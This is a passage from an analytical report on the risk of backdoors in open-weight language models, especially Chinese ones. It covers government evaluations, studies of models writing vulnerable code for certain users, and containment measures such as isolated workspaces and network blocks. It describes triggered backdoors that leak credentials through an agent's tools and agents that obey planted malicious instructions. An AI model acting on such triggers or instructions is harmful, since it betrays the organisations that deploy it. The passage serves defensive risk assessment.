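Laboratory results can also end up in lists of real events. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. According to its AI-generated explanation, it counts as an incident because the models produced vulnerable code, but the explanation doesn't identify a company that the code harmed. Mithril Security did put its altered model on Hugging Face in 2023, but as a demonstration.

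So the company can't derive its 1% prior from a record of attacks, and it should repeat the calculation with other values. With a prior of 10%, a clean scan would leave a 1.3% chance of a backdoor even if the scanner could detect every kind, and a positive scan with a 21% false-alarm rate would mean a 32% chance.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Much of the public argument about the prior probability that a model has a backdoor concerns models from China. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. In the foreword, the committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees add that models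 are harder to trace than equipment and that the Chinese developers increasingly answer to their government.

Fedasiuk notes that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to support state intelligence work. This is a reason to assign a higher prior probability of a backdoor to a model from a Chinese publisher, though it is evidence of what the state could demand, not of what any developer has done. A developer that planted a backdoor would also risk a good deal, because anyone who kept a copy of the weights could keep examining them for years.

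Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the companies in the report chose Chinese models for their low cost, easy customisation and good performance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models from Alibaba for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash said replacing one embedded model could take six months but it could move most other uses almost immediately, which makes the comparison with Huawei less exact.

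Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Hosting in the United States would not stop a backdoored agent trained to send data out through its own tools.

The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A buyer could welcome these three measures whatever the model's nationality. Fedasiuk supports minimum security standards but opposes an outright ban because he thinks it would be unenforceable when so many sites host copies. A ban could also cover thousands of models that unconnected developers have fine-tuned. In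 the state-media article *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, August 2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### What official evaluations have found

The US government's main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the president's 2025 AI Action Plan called for CAISI to help assess adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

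The published summaries of CAISI's evaluations report serious weaknesses but mention no test for backdoors. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Any outsider can exploit these weaknesses without a secret trigger, so they are reasons for caution but not signs of a backdoor.

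Later evaluations mostly measured ability. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in April, but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Governments may have run other tests in secret, and the House report has a classified annex, but a company has to decide without seeing either.

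The closest thing to public evidence of a trigger comes from tests for insecure code, including CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1. In another set of tests, Booz Allen, a US government contractor, found that three of four Chinese models repeatedly wrote vulnerable code, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. But it could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs because of refusals. If the models refused some kinds of user more often than others, the results for different users may not be comparable.

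In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. That is a relative increase, so a rate of 20% would become about 24%. The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, removed the model's political alignment, which fits a side effect of political training better than a separately planted backdoor. Hirundo publishes the modified model, so it has an interest in the result. As of November 1, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

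### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can leak a credential only if it can read the credential and has somewhere to send it. The company can run the agent in an isolated workspace that contains the code it needs but no passwords or keys. It can also block all network access except to a few approved addresses, such as an internal server with approved software packages. The network block would stop the upload in Zhan and colleagues' attack, and would also keep a short command from fetching a longer program from an unknown server. The operating system and network should enforce these limits, because a triggered model may ignore instructions in its prompt.

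After fine-tuning, a backdoor can still work in a few per cent of attempts, which an attacker can exploit by trying many times. A network block works equally well however many times the attacker tries. It also contains agents that have no backdoor but obey malicious text, the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

An agent can still leak data through permitted addresses. It could publish a secret on a permitted public code-hosting site, or put private information into a query to a permitted search engine, much as Zhang and Pei's agent did. An agent that reads private data should therefore have no way to send free text outside the company, which can give web research to a separate agent without access to that data.

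| Target behaviour | Do these limits stop it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading credentials | Yes, if none are within reach | Short-lived keys with few rights, where the agent must have some |
| Downloading and running a program | Yes, unless a permitted address hosts it | Approved packages only |
| Writing code with a security flaw | No | Security testing as well as code review |
| Giving a wrong label | No | A check by a person or another sensor |
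| Answering harmful requests | No | Restricting who can send prompts |
| Repeating private fine-tuning data | No | Training on responses only, and limiting queries |
| Wasting computation | No | Caps on tokens and running time |

Insecure code is the most important risk that isolation leaves open for a coding agent, because the code later runs outside the isolated workspace. A build script written by the agent might run on a server that holds the credentials the company kept from the agent. The company therefore has to apply the same limits wherever it first runs the agent's code. Ordinary review may not catch the flaws, since the insecure code in Booz Allen's study passed standard code review and failed only under security testing.

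### The company's decision

Suppose the model would save the company $150,000 a year, and a leak of its production credentials would cost $20 million. If a backdoor would certainly cause that leak within the year, a 1% chance that the model has one means an expected loss of $200,000, so the company should reject the model. If a scanner that detects half of all backdoors finds none, the expected loss falls to about $112,000, and the company should accept the model. The decision depends on the scanner's assumed detection rate, which the company can't check.

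Now suppose the company keeps its production credentials out of the agent's reach, and the worst remaining leak would cost $1 million. Even if the clean scan is worthless and the chance of a leak is still 1%, the expected loss is only $10,000. The company can then use the model without deciding how much to trust the scan. A company that could not survive a $20 million loss should limit the agent's access even if the expected benefit of using the model exceeds the expected loss.

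The calculation leaves out security flaws in the code, which can cost far more than a leaked key. The company could let the agent work on internal tools and keep it away from code that handles logins and payments. If the company needs a model for that code, or for an agent that must hold production credentials, it has good reason to pay more for one whose training an independent party has checked.
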